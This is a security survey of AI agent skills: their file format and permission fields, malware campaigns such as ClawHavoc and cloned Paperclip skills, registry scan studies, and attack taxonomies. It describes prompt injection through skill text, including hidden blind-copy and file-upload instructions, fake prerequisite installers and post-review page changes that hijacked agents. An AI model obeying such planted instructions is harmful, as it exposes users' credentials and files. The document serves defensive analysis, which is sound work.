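# Security analysis of AI agent skills: attack taxonomies, formal permission checks and runtime defences

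## What an agent skill is and how it runs

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and the surrounding software carries them out. A skill can hold a company's rules for reviewing code or a method for summarising spreadsheets, and the model needs no retraining to use it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now governs the standard, and several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

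People share skills through marketplaces, which are public registries where anyone can install a stranger's work. Li and colleagues report that community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of packages. The major ones require no security review before publication. An installed skill becomes part of the agent's supply chain, which includes everything a running agent depends on that others made or can change, and how it reaches the agent. The skill usually works through the agent's own access to files, passwords and the network, and attackers have already used that access to steal credentials. Defenders can examine a skill before installation, restrict the agent while it runs, or both. How well either approach works depends on what the skill contains and when the agent reads it.

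### The files of a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, and suggests three optional folders: `scripts/` for programs, `references/` for documents and `assets/` for templates and data. SKILL.md opens with a short header of named fields. The `name` can be up to 64 characters long and must match the name of the skill's folder. The `description` can be up to 1,024 characters long and should cover what the skill does and when an agent should use it. Four more fields are optional: `license`, `compatibility`, `metadata` and `allowed-tools`. The body follows the header and is ordinary prose with no required format.

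A harmless skill for summarising spreadsheets might have this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: sheet-summary
description: Summarises spreadsheets. Use when the user asks
  what an .xlsx or .csv file contains.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3 *)
---
Run scripts/summarise.py on the file the user names.
Report the number of rows, the column names and any gaps.
If a column's type is unclear, read references/column-types.md.
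```

The skill's folder also contains `summarise.py`, a script that counts rows and missing values, and `column-types.md`, which has notes on telling dates from account numbers. Only English sentences connect these parts. The format has no check that the body stays within what the description says, and the standard's own validation tool covers the header and the naming rules. In the week of the standard's release, the software developer Simon Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", giving the `metadata` and `allowed-tools` fields as examples (Willison, 2025).

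### From installation to a running script

Suppose a user of OpenClaw, an agent program whose public registry is ClawHub, wants this skill. OpenClaw's *Skills* gives a single install command, which by default puts the folder in the `skills/` directory of the agent's workspace. ClawHub shows its security scan results before installation. An administrator can also have OpenClaw run a local policy program first, and the installation stops if that program fails to return a valid decision.

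Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can load skills from folders without using a registry. Its *Extend Claude with skills* lists a personal folder, whose skills load in every project on the machine, and a project folder inside a code repository. Anyone who downloads a repository and starts Claude Code there therefore also gets the repository's skills, possibly without having decided to install any.

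When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). OpenClaw first drops any skill whose stated requirements the machine does not meet, then writes the names and descriptions of the rest into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. The model's context, the text it works from, now contains a line about a spreadsheet skill but none of that skill's instructions.

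The user now asks what is in `sales.xlsx`. The model itself compares the request with the descriptions and picks a skill. Li and colleagues write this choice as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 when the agent judges a skill with name and description m relevant to a request q, and 0 otherwise. They point out that the skill's author wrote m and so influences whether the agent selects the skill.

Once the model has picked `sheet-summary`, the agent loads the body of SKILL.md, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. In Claude Code, the body enters the conversation as a single message and stays there for later turns. To follow the body's first sentence, the model issues a command that runs `summarise.py` on `sales.xlsx`. Running the script adds only its output to the context, not its source code. An agent could read the script first, but the loading sequence doesn't require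 this. If the script also sent the spreadsheet to another computer, the model would still receive the same row count.

What such a script could access depends on where it runs. A *sandbox* is an execution environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes a program can access. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. However, Claude Code now offers optional isolation modes. Sandboxing is also configurable in OpenClaw, which advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

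Claude Code also lets a skill's body contain commands in a special notation. The software runs these commands and replaces them with their output before the model receives the text, so the model cannot prevent them from running. Claude Code checks each command against the user's permission rules and, outside its automatic mode, abandons the skill if the rules do not already allow the command. The skill's own `allowed-tools` line can allow the command, although the user's explicit deny or ask rules still override that line. A setting disables these commands for skills from users, projects and plugins.

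### Permission fields

Agent Skills defines the `allowed-tools` field as a list of tools "pre-approved to run", labels it experimental and warns that support varies between products. In Claude Code, the agent may use the listed tools without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill, and this permission ends when the user sends another message. Despite the field's name, the agent can still call every other tool, subject to the user's ordinary permission settings. If the line were deleted from `sheet-summary`, the agent would keep all its tools, but the user would have to approve the Python command unless another rule already allowed it.

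The example also grants more permissions than the skill needs. `Bash(python3 *)` pre-approves every Python command, but a spreadsheet summariser requires only one file and one script. This breaks *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. Claude Code also accepts a narrower entry with the full path of the bundled script, and its documentation shows both styles.

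Claude Code has a field that does restrict a skill, `disallowed-tools`, which removes the listed tools from the agent until the user's next message. But the skill's author writes this field too, so it protects against unintended behaviour in an honest author's skill but not against a dishonest author, who will leave it out. Claude Code also silently ignores field names it does not recognise, so a misspelling leaves the tools in place. The field is not part of the common standard, and Anthropic's claude.ai service rejects uploaded skills that contain it. To block tools in a way that no skill can override, the user has to write deny rules in the agent's own settings.

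| Field | Where it applies | Effect | Does it restrict the skill's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` | The standard; support varies | Pre-approves the listed tools | No |
| `disallowed-tools` | Claude Code | Removes the listed tools until the user's next message | Yes, if the author includes it |
| `disable-model-invocation` | Claude Code, OpenClaw | Stops the model from starting the skill on its own | No, only how it starts |
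| `compatibility` | The standard | Describes requirements in prose, such as network access | No |
| `metadata.openclaw.requires` | OpenClaw | Loads the skill only if certain programs, variables or settings exist | No |

When a skill lists an API key under `requires`, OpenClaw checks that the key exists before loading the skill. Listing a key is not a request for permission, and it does not limit which other keys the skill may use. OpenClaw also lets an administrator choose which skills each agent can see, with the warning that this does not control what the agent does in a shell. Its list of optional header fields does not include `allowed-tools`.

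Even Anthropic's own products have handled `allowed-tools` differently. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field but the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building other agents, does not read it. A note in Claude Code's documentation describes the same difference. They conclude that a declaration which "binds under one runtime" and is ignored under another does not help someone decide whether to install a skill. The conclusion holds, but "binds" overstates the field's effect, since in Claude Code it only expands what the agent may do without asking for permission.

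They also describe a *consent gap*. The user, having read the description and perhaps the body, approves only the actions that a skill declares. But the skill can direct the agent to take any action available to the agent, in every later session, even after someone has changed the skill's text. This overstates the gap for Claude Code with ordinary permission prompts, because the user's settings still govern each tool the skill doesn't list. The gap remains for scripts, though, because the prompt displays only the command. A user who approves the command that runs `summarise.py` has approved whatever the script does.

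*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter rule in its formal definition of a skill, under which a skill may activate only if the current context permits every tool it declares. No field in the common header enforces this rule. The rule would also miss requests for anything the skill never declared, because it checks only declared tools.

### Packages, MCP servers and text that a model should obey

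An ordinary software package, such as a Python library, also brings a stranger's code onto the user's machine and commonly runs with the user's privileges. But a computer executes that code by fixed rules, so an analyst can work out its behaviour from the code, though often with difficulty. A skill has such code in its `scripts/` folder, but its body takes effect only when a model interprets it, and the interpretation varies with the model, the request and the rest of the conversation. Li and colleagues therefore assume that a defender can inspect everything in a skill and still not foresee all the behaviour it will produce across possible requests. According to Badhe and colleagues' comparison, a user can verify a tool or a fixed workflow before use, but can verify a skill only partly.

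The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, each with a schema that lists its inputs and their types. A spreadsheet server might offer a tool called `summarise` that takes a file name as its input. The model supplies the file name and the server produces the summary, whereas a skill gives the model a page of prose to follow. An MCP server therefore has less room to instruct the model, but Li and colleagues still rate MCP's separation of instructions from data as partial, because it relies on the agent's software behaving correctly. They also note that a server may run locally with the user's access and needs no review before publication. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, had tighter limits. They ran on the provider's machines,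 passed a mandatory review and could do only what they declared in their manifest, a machine-readable file or header that lists what an extension may do. Few developers wrote plugins, which required knowing how to program, whereas anyone who can describe a procedure can write a skill.

*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input to make the model act against the user's wishes. A cell in `sales.xlsx` could contain an instruction to email the file to a stranger, and the model might comply. The natural remedy is to separate instructions from data reliably, so that an agent treats every cell as data and does not follow instructions in it. Li and colleagues compare database queries, where the query and its values travel through separate channels, so no value can become a command. Skills have no such channels, and the skill's instructions, the user's request and the spreadsheet's contents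 all reach the model as text.

Even a perfect method of separating instructions from data would not establish whether a skill is trustworthy. The user installs a skill so that the model will follow the body of SKILL.md, so the method would label both honest and malicious text there as instructions and let it through. A command addressed to the model is suspicious in a web page or an email, but commands are the normal content of a skill. A defender therefore needs other grounds for a decision, such as evidence of who wrote the text and that nobody has altered it since, or a limit on the damage the agent could do by following it.

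How much authority a skill's body carries is unsettled. Li and colleagues place an activated skill at "operator level", equal to the system prompt, but acknowledge that models differ when a skill's instruction contradicts the user's request. The specification assigns skills no rank, and Claude Code delivers the body as a message in the conversation.

### Checking skills and scoring the checks

*Static analysis* means examining a skill's files without running them. It might show that `summarise.py` opens one file and never opens a network connection. An analysis has *soundness* if it finds every violation of the kind it models. A sound check for network use would report every connection the script could make, but it might also report some the script could never make, because soundness allows false alarms. A sound check that covers only Python code can still miss a sentence in SKILL.md that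 tells the agent to upload the spreadsheet.

Many scanners make no claim to soundness, and researchers score them on skills whose status they already know. *Precision* is the share of flagged skills that really are malicious. *Recall* is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags. Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious, and flags 60, of which 45 are malicious. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%. *F1* combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

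F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is about 0.82. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, because their harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two.

Precision also depends on how common malicious skills are in the test. If the same 50 malicious skills were among 10,000 skills and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, it would still catch 45 but would raise about 157 false alarms instead of 15. Recall would stay at 90%, while precision would fall to about 22% and F1 to about 0.36. A scanner can therefore score higher on a test set full of malicious skills than it would in a marketplace where they are rare. For defences that act while the agent runs, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their goal.

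## Attacks recorded on skill marketplaces

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that in December 2025 security researchers at Cato CTRL built a demonstration skill that posed as an image converter and could download and run ransomware. By the end of January 2026, criminals were using skills on ClawHub to steal passwords, and researchers have since documented attacks on other registries. Many of the accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and each company counted something slightly different.

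### ClawHavoc

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the incident-response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven accounts began releasing 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from an account called hightower6eu. The security company Koi disclosed the attacks on 1 February and named the campaign ClawHavoc. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Yomtov validated each finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills, and Koi attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc because they used nearly identical tactics.

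The malicious skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers, and had detailed, professional-looking documentation. Antiy puts its length at 500 to 700 lines and suspects that AI wrote it. Under "Prerequisites", the documentation listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a link to an archive containing a trojan that recorded keystrokes. Mac users got a terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it takes system and browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and SSH keys.

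In this attack, the user ran the helper program outside the agent, where the agent's permission rules did not apply. The attack exploited no flaw in OpenClaw and did not need to mislead a model. An agent with shell access could also have followed the "Prerequisites" section on its own. Koi's post, written in the voice of the agent that helped with the audit, treats that as the natural thing for an agent to do.

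The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two contained a working market-search script with one added line that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. A weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, which holds keys for paid AI services, to an outside address. The last three offered a fake authentication tool, much as ClawHavoc offered its helper program. The market-search and weather skills used bundled code to attack, so limits on the agent's file and network access could have helped against them, but not against a command that the user pasted into a terminal.

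### Why the counts differ

Koi's audit found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of those on ClawHub at the time. On 16 February the company raised its total to 824, by which time ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The new total includes every kind of malicious skill Koi had found, such as fake security scanners, and not only those from ClawHavoc. It also appears to be cumulative, and ClawHub had already removed many of the earlier finds, so dividing 824 by 10,700 would not give the share of skills on ClawHub that were malicious that day.

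Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, eleven days before Koi reported 824. It searched ClawHub's historical repository, which includes packages the site no longer offers, and traced the 1,184 to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067. Antiy also defined the ClawHavoc campaign more broadly than Koi did. Its examples include a market-search backdoor and the weather skill, both of which Koi kept separate. ClawHub still held 3,498 skills after the first removals, but most of the 1,184 were no longer among them, so the 1,184 cannot be given as a percentage of the 3,498.

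The security company Bitdefender found a higher rate, with malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. Bitdefender chose which skills to analyse, so they may not be representative of the whole registry.

Several firms also published download figures. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports 7,743 downloads of a single malicious skill, which ClawHub removed on 3 February. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, attributes almost 7,000 downloads to one account's skills. Antiy found 60 packages from another account still available after the clean-up, with 14,285 downloads in total. These figures don't count victims, because a download may come from a researcher or an automated scanner, and a ClawHavoc skill did nothing to a user who ignored its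 "Prerequisites" section. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* also reports a flaw that let any attacker move a skill to first place in ClawHub's rankings, so a high rank was poor evidence that other people had tried a skill and found it safe.

### What ClawHub changed

The Hacker News reported that when the campaign began, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, responded by adding a reporting feature. A signed-in user can have up to 20 active reports. According to its documentation, ClawHub hides a skill by default after more than three different users have reported it, though Antiy gives the threshold as three or more. On 3 February, the project announced that it had removed the skills in question by hand.

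Users can report a problem only after they notice it, so password theft that leaves no visible sign goes unreported. A few hostile accounts could also presumably get an honest competitor's skill hidden by reporting it. Antiy calls the measures necessary but far from sufficient. The company, which sells this kind of work, recommends automated analysis of code and text, test runs in a sandbox and a dedicated response team.

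OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). ClawHavoc suggests that such scanning can catch malware but may miss a skill that delivers it. Antiy lists a VirusTotal result in which 26 of 65 engines detected the Mac stealer. But the typical ClawHavoc package contained only a small data file and a SKILL.md with a link or command in it. The stealer was on the attacker's server, so a scan of the package alone would not have examined it. Antivirus signatures are even less suited to detecting harmful instructions in plain English.

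### Two scans of other registries

Two academic studies examined skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, registries that index skills from public GitHub repositories. Neither study covered ClawHub. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025. They dropped duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. Their scanner, SkillScan, searched each skill's text and scripts for suspicious patterns and ran a set of language-model security filters. It sent the 12,847 skills flagged by either method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which confirmed at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of them, or 26.1% of the 31,132 analysed.

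In this study, "vulnerability" covers deliberately harmful code, careless code that someone else could exploit, and patterns that might be dangerous whatever the author intended. In a sample that the researchers sorted by hand and by keyword, the most frequent of the 14 patterns was a dependency with no fixed version, a common lapse that they rate as low severity. Security testing tools also raise the total, since they handle passwords and attack code by design. Without them, the rate falls to 24.8%. Repeated runs of the classifier also gave different results for some skills, and the researchers estimate that the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

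The study reports that 5.2% of skills show patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". SkillScan assigned that label by the type of pattern, and nobody ran the skills to see what they did. The study also describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but 2.12 is an odds ratio. Since 26.1% of all skills are vulnerable and 11.5% have scripts, roughly 40% of skills with scripts are vulnerable, compared with 24% of the rest, so skills with scripts are about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable.

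Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for skills that were malicious beyond reasonable doubt. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries. They narrowed these to 4,287 candidates using pattern matching and GPT-5.2, which read the instructions. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it read, changed and sent. Two researchers independently examined the 762 candidates that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected.

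That figure is a lower bound. The test run excluded the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The team rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test run had missed because they needed more than one session to unfold. If that share holds for all 4,130, the test run missed about 80 attacks, about half the number it confirmed. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained code that waits for some condition the test did not produce, and it is unknown how much of that code is harmful. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The paper presents the removals as independent validation, but they are weak evidence because a registry may well remove a reported skill as a precaution.

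### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

The roughly 160-fold difference between the December figure of 26.1% and the January figure of 0.16% reflects what each study counted, not a fall in danger on the registries they share. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted skills in which something could go wrong, including through honest mistakes, while Liu, Chen and colleagues counted skills that behaved harmfully in a test and that two people judged to be intentional abuse. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for a single collection of 3,984 skills, with a critical security issue in 13.4% of them, or about 530 skills, but only 76 confirmed malicious payloads.

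| Source | Registry | Basis | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub | 2,857 skills on offer | Skills judged malicious | 341 |
| Koi, update | ClawHub | Repeated scans as the registry passed 10,700 | Skills judged malicious, cumulative | 824 |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub | Historical repository | Malicious packages, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Several | 3,984 skills | Critical issues; confirmed malicious payloads | 13.4%; 76 |
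| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 31,132 skills | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour confirmed in a test run | 157 (0.16%) |

Rates of malicious skills vary with the registry and when it is audited. Koi's 12% rate for ClawHub largely reflects one campaign, because Koi audited the registry at the height of a mass upload. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills from a single template. Each imitated a different brand and promised to keep the user's credentials safe, but installed a program from the attacker's server.

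Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills and found 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. The same publisher's template affects this result because it accounts for 370 of the 632. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, the least favourable case, the other skills would have 162 of their 262 vulnerabilities there, or about 62%. SKILL.md would remain the most common place, though by a smaller margin.

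The paper's conclusion that defenders need tools that understand natural language is only partly right, because SKILL.md can contain shell commands as well as prose. Of the 632 vulnerabilities, 209 manipulate the agent through its instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md must be of other types, such as downloading and running a remote program. A simple text search can find many such commands if it covers SKILL.md as well as the scripts. The paper itself describes the large template campaign as easy to recognise, since its skills share 26 identical lines.

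Attacks written in prose are rarer and harder to detect this way. One email skill in the collection contained an instruction to add an attacker's address to the blind-copy field of certain messages without asking or telling the user. Another skill was a near-copy of a legitimate presentation tool, with three added lines of instructions to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

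### Official-looking names and cloned skills

In June 2026 Manifold Security found 23 plugins on ClawHub whose names began with `@openclaw` or `@clawhub` but whose owners had no connection with either project. Such a prefix, called a scope, normally identifies the publisher, and using someone else's is known as scope squatting. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub had not restricted these scopes to their owners for every package already published. Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June, and within two days ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and created a procedure for disputing names, according to HEAL Security.

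VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that Manifold found no outright malicious code in the plugins, so the episode belongs with the vulnerabilities rather than the confirmed attacks. However, some of the plugins could make payments or export an agent's configuration, and a later update could have exploited a misleading name to commit theft.

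In July an attacker added malicious instructions to skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, after the skills had begun to gather installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. On 2 July the attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were gathering installs, and their text was still identical to the original. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document that told agents to fetch and run a remote program, which collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. By then the skills were on the registry's trending list, and they stayed available until 2 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

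The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. It referred the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, and some skills reached that document only through another skill. A reviewer who opened only the SKILL.md of one of those skills would have found no harmful command. The attacker also published two ordinary Python packages with the same kind of stealer. Other researchers caught one package in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills were malicious for three weeks before they were removed.

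Zenity puts the family's total at more than 1.7 million installs but says it does not know the number of victims. The total combines the counters of several skills, some of them near 300,000 each, so a person who installed the whole family would be counted several times. Some installs also predate the malicious version. Even with that version, the theft required the agent to follow the setup document or the user to run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. Zenity therefore advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and otherwise as exposed and in need of checking. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers had reserved for later use. Removing a skill from the registry does not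 delete copies already on users' machines, so anyone who installed one of the Paperclip clones still has to remove it by hand.

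## Classifying attacks by stage of a skill's life

The cloned Paperclip skills turned malicious only after publication and persisted after they were removed from the registry. A different check could have helped at each point, so several researchers classify attacks by stage of the skill's life. Others classify them by technique or by what the skill does to its victim. The choice matters to defenders because a check built from a list of attacks tends to miss attacks that aren't on it. None of the six schemes below has a separate entry for the false prerequisite, the main trick in the ClawHavoc campaign.

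### SkillFortify's phases, classes and attackers

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool for analysing skills before installation. It divides a skill's life into five phases. At *install*, the user's software fetches the package from a registry. At *load*, the agent reads the manifest, loads any code the skill depends on and shows the skill's description to the model. At *configure*, someone supplies settings such as API keys, network addresses and access limits. At *execute*, the skill runs. At *persist*, it writes logs, files or other data to lasting storage. Simple skills may skip a phase. For example, the spreadsheet summariser `sheet-summary` has nothing to configure.

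Bhardwaj then defines six classes of attack. *Data exfiltration* sends secrets such as API keys or conversation history to the attacker. *Privilege escalation* gives a skill access beyond the capabilities it declares. *Prompt injection* manipulates the model through text in a skill's metadata, configuration templates or tool results. The other three classes concern names. In *dependency confusion*, an attacker publishes a public skill under the name of a company's private one, so that the installer fetches the wrong package. *Typosquatting* uses a slight misspelling, such as `weahter-api` for `weather-api`. *Namespace squatting* is Bhardwaj's term for scope squatting, which was used for the 23 ClawHub plugins with official-looking names.

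A tick in this table marks each phase in which Bhardwaj considers an attack of that class possible:

| Attack class | Install | Load | Configure | Execute | Persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Privilege escalation | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Prompt injection | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Dependency confusion | ✓ | | | | |
| Typosquatting | ✓ | | | | |
| Namespace squatting | ✓ | | | | |

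In Bhardwaj's notation, Φ(c) is the set of phases for class c, and the attack surface is the set of all pairs (π, c) where phase π belongs to Φ(c). It has 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 pairs. The total depends on how narrowly the classes are defined. For example, a single class for misleading names would cover the same attacks with eight pairs.

The classes also describe different parts of an attack. Typosquatting is a way to get a package to the user, prompt injection is a technique for steering a model, and data exfiltration is a result. A skill with a misspelt name that steals keys therefore belongs to two classes. Bhardwaj allows for this with a *forward propagation property*, under which an attack that begins in one phase can take effect in any later one.

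Bhardwaj's descriptions of the phases mention three dangers missing from the table's ten pairs: an attacker taking over a registry (install), code that runs during start-up (load), and tampering with stored data that later sessions rely on (persist). A checklist based on the ten pairs would therefore not have covered a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that Li and colleagues describe. It let a downloaded repository run commands as the agent started, before the user saw any prompt about trusting it.

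Bhardwaj also distinguishes four kinds of attacker by the access they have:

| Attacker | Access | Attack classes available |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious author | Writes and publishes the skill | All six |
| Compromised registry | Can change any skill the registry holds | All six |
| Supply chain attacker | Alters a package on which the skill depends | Exfiltration, escalation, prompt injection, dependency confusion |
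| Insider | Changes the skill as an authorised developer or maintainer | Exfiltration, escalation, prompt injection |

The ClawHavoc publishers and the Paperclip cloner were malicious authors. Someone who controls a registry can replace the genuine skill and so has little need for a misspelt name, but none of the six classes covers replacement. Bhardwaj orders the four kinds of attacker by increasing access and decreasing detectability. The ordering by access is doubtful, because an insider may be able to change only one project, while a compromised registry exposes every skill it holds.

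### Two other lifecycles

Li and colleagues begin earlier, when the author writes the skill. Their phases are creation, distribution, deployment and execution. During deployment, the user installs the skill and gives it authority. They treat the phases as a cycle because an author can revise a published skill at any time. However, they classify attacks by technique, listing nineteen scenarios in seven categories and labelling each scenario with the phase in which it originates.

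| Category | Scenarios | Fixable under the current standard |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Supply chain compromise | Typosquatting; inflated rankings; hijacked repositories; invented package names that attackers later register; copies that survive removal | 4 of 5 |
| T2 Consent abuse | The consent gap; changes after installation; declared limits that some agents ignore | 0 of 3 |
| T3 Prompt injection | Instructions the author wrote into SKILL.md; instructions in outside content the skill retrieves | 1 of 2 |
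| T4 Code execution | Malicious scripts; dependencies that turn malicious later; code fetched from a remote address | 2 of 3 |
| T5 Data exfiltration | Theft of credentials, environment variables or source code | 0 of 3 |
| T6 Persistence | Tampering with the agent's memory files or its configuration | 2 of 2 |
| T7 Multi-agent propagation | Instructions that spread from one agent to others | 0 of 1 |

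The last column counts the scenarios that Li and colleagues think can already be mitigated without changing the skills standard. Nine scenarios qualify, eight need a new standard and two remain open: malicious instructions in SKILL.md, and copies that remain after a skill is removed. They place data exfiltration among the eight because they want skills to declare the files and addresses they will use, which does require a new standard. This classification is questionable, since an agent that blocks unknown network addresses can already prevent some theft.

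Li and colleagues say they separate scenarios by attack vector, not by consequence, so that a technique used for two purposes appears only once. Their T5 category breaks this rule, because its scenarios differ in what the attacker steals. They justify one of the splits by explaining that stealing environment variables leaves no record of file access, so a defender has to detect it differently.

Badhe and Tiwari's *Agent Skill Security* (2026) divides a skill's life into six stages: authoring, storage, retrieval, selection, execution and evolution. It sorts attacks by the trust assumption that fails at each stage. At authoring, for example, everyone downstream assumes the skill's description matches its behaviour. At storage, they assume nobody has altered the package. An attacker can break that assumption by replacing a repaired version with an older one that still carries a valid signature.

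Retrieval and selection cover the agent's choice among skills, which Bhardwaj includes in the load stage. An attacker might stuff a skill's description with keywords so that a search returns it, or invent ratings and certificates so that the model selects it. Keyword stuffing matters most for agents that search a large library. Claude Code and OpenClaw show the model every available description, so an attacker there only needs to influence selection.

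The evolution stage covers updates, for which SkillFortify has no phase. A later version of a skill might request network access or contain new instructions while its description stays the same, as happened with the Paperclip clones. Badhe and Tiwari list some attacks under more than one stage. Inflated permission requests appear under both authoring and storage, and prompt injection appears under both storage and selection. This repetition can help defenders decide where to place checks, but it makes the scheme awkward for counting attacks.

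A change can also happen outside the package. Li and colleagues report that researchers at Air Security published a skill in June 2026 that told agents to consult a web page. After the skill passed review, the researchers changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents without changing the skill's own files. Li and colleagues classify this as both indirect injection and modification after installation. SkillFortify's closest match is prompt injection at the execute stage, which covers how the text took effect but not that it arrived after the review.

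### Sorting by technique and by behaviour

A *kill chain* describes an attack as a series of steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues adapted a kill chain from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and used it to label the 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious. They defined 14 patterns in six phases, keeping those that matched documented incidents or known categories of risk.

| Phase | Patterns | Share of the 157 skills |
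|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searching the file system; scanning the network | 7.6% |
| Credential access | Collecting keys from the environment; reading credential files | 68.2% |
| Execution | Command injection; downloading and running code | 75.2% |
| Defence evasion | Obfuscated code; hidden instructions | 15.9% |
| Exfiltration | Sending data out; leaking the agent's context | 57.3% |
| Impact | Overriding instructions; manipulating behaviour; excessive permissions; privilege escalation | 69.4% |

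Thirteen of the patterns occurred. Network scanning was absent, which the researchers attribute to skills already running inside an authenticated environment. The median skill covered three phases. This chain starts once the skill is on the machine, so it does not cover how the skill got there. It also has no phase for persistence, although the researchers name persistence as one of the attacker's three goals.

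Liu, Chen and colleagues used the labels to look for patterns that occur together. They describe two types of malicious skill. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run remote code without overriding the agent's instructions, while the 16 "Agent Hijackers" override the instructions without downloading and running remote code. Eight skills did both and 23 did neither. Instruction override appeared in 8 of the 118 skills that ran remote code (7%) and in 16 of the other 39 (41%).

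Much of that contrast may come from a single template, which produced 85 of the 157 skills, all of which installed a remote program. If all 85 are Data Thieves, excluding them leaves 33 skills with remote code. Instruction override appears in 8 of these (24%), compared with 41% of the skills without remote code. With so few skills, this difference could be due to chance. The two types may be real, but the collection is weak evidence that attackers in general choose between them.

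*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a test collection for malware detectors in which each malicious skill has three labels. The first is the *attack vector*: code injection, prompt injection, or a mixture in which the instructions prepare something that a script then uses. The second is the behaviour, from B1 to B15. The third is the insertion strategy, meaning where in the skill the malicious part sits.

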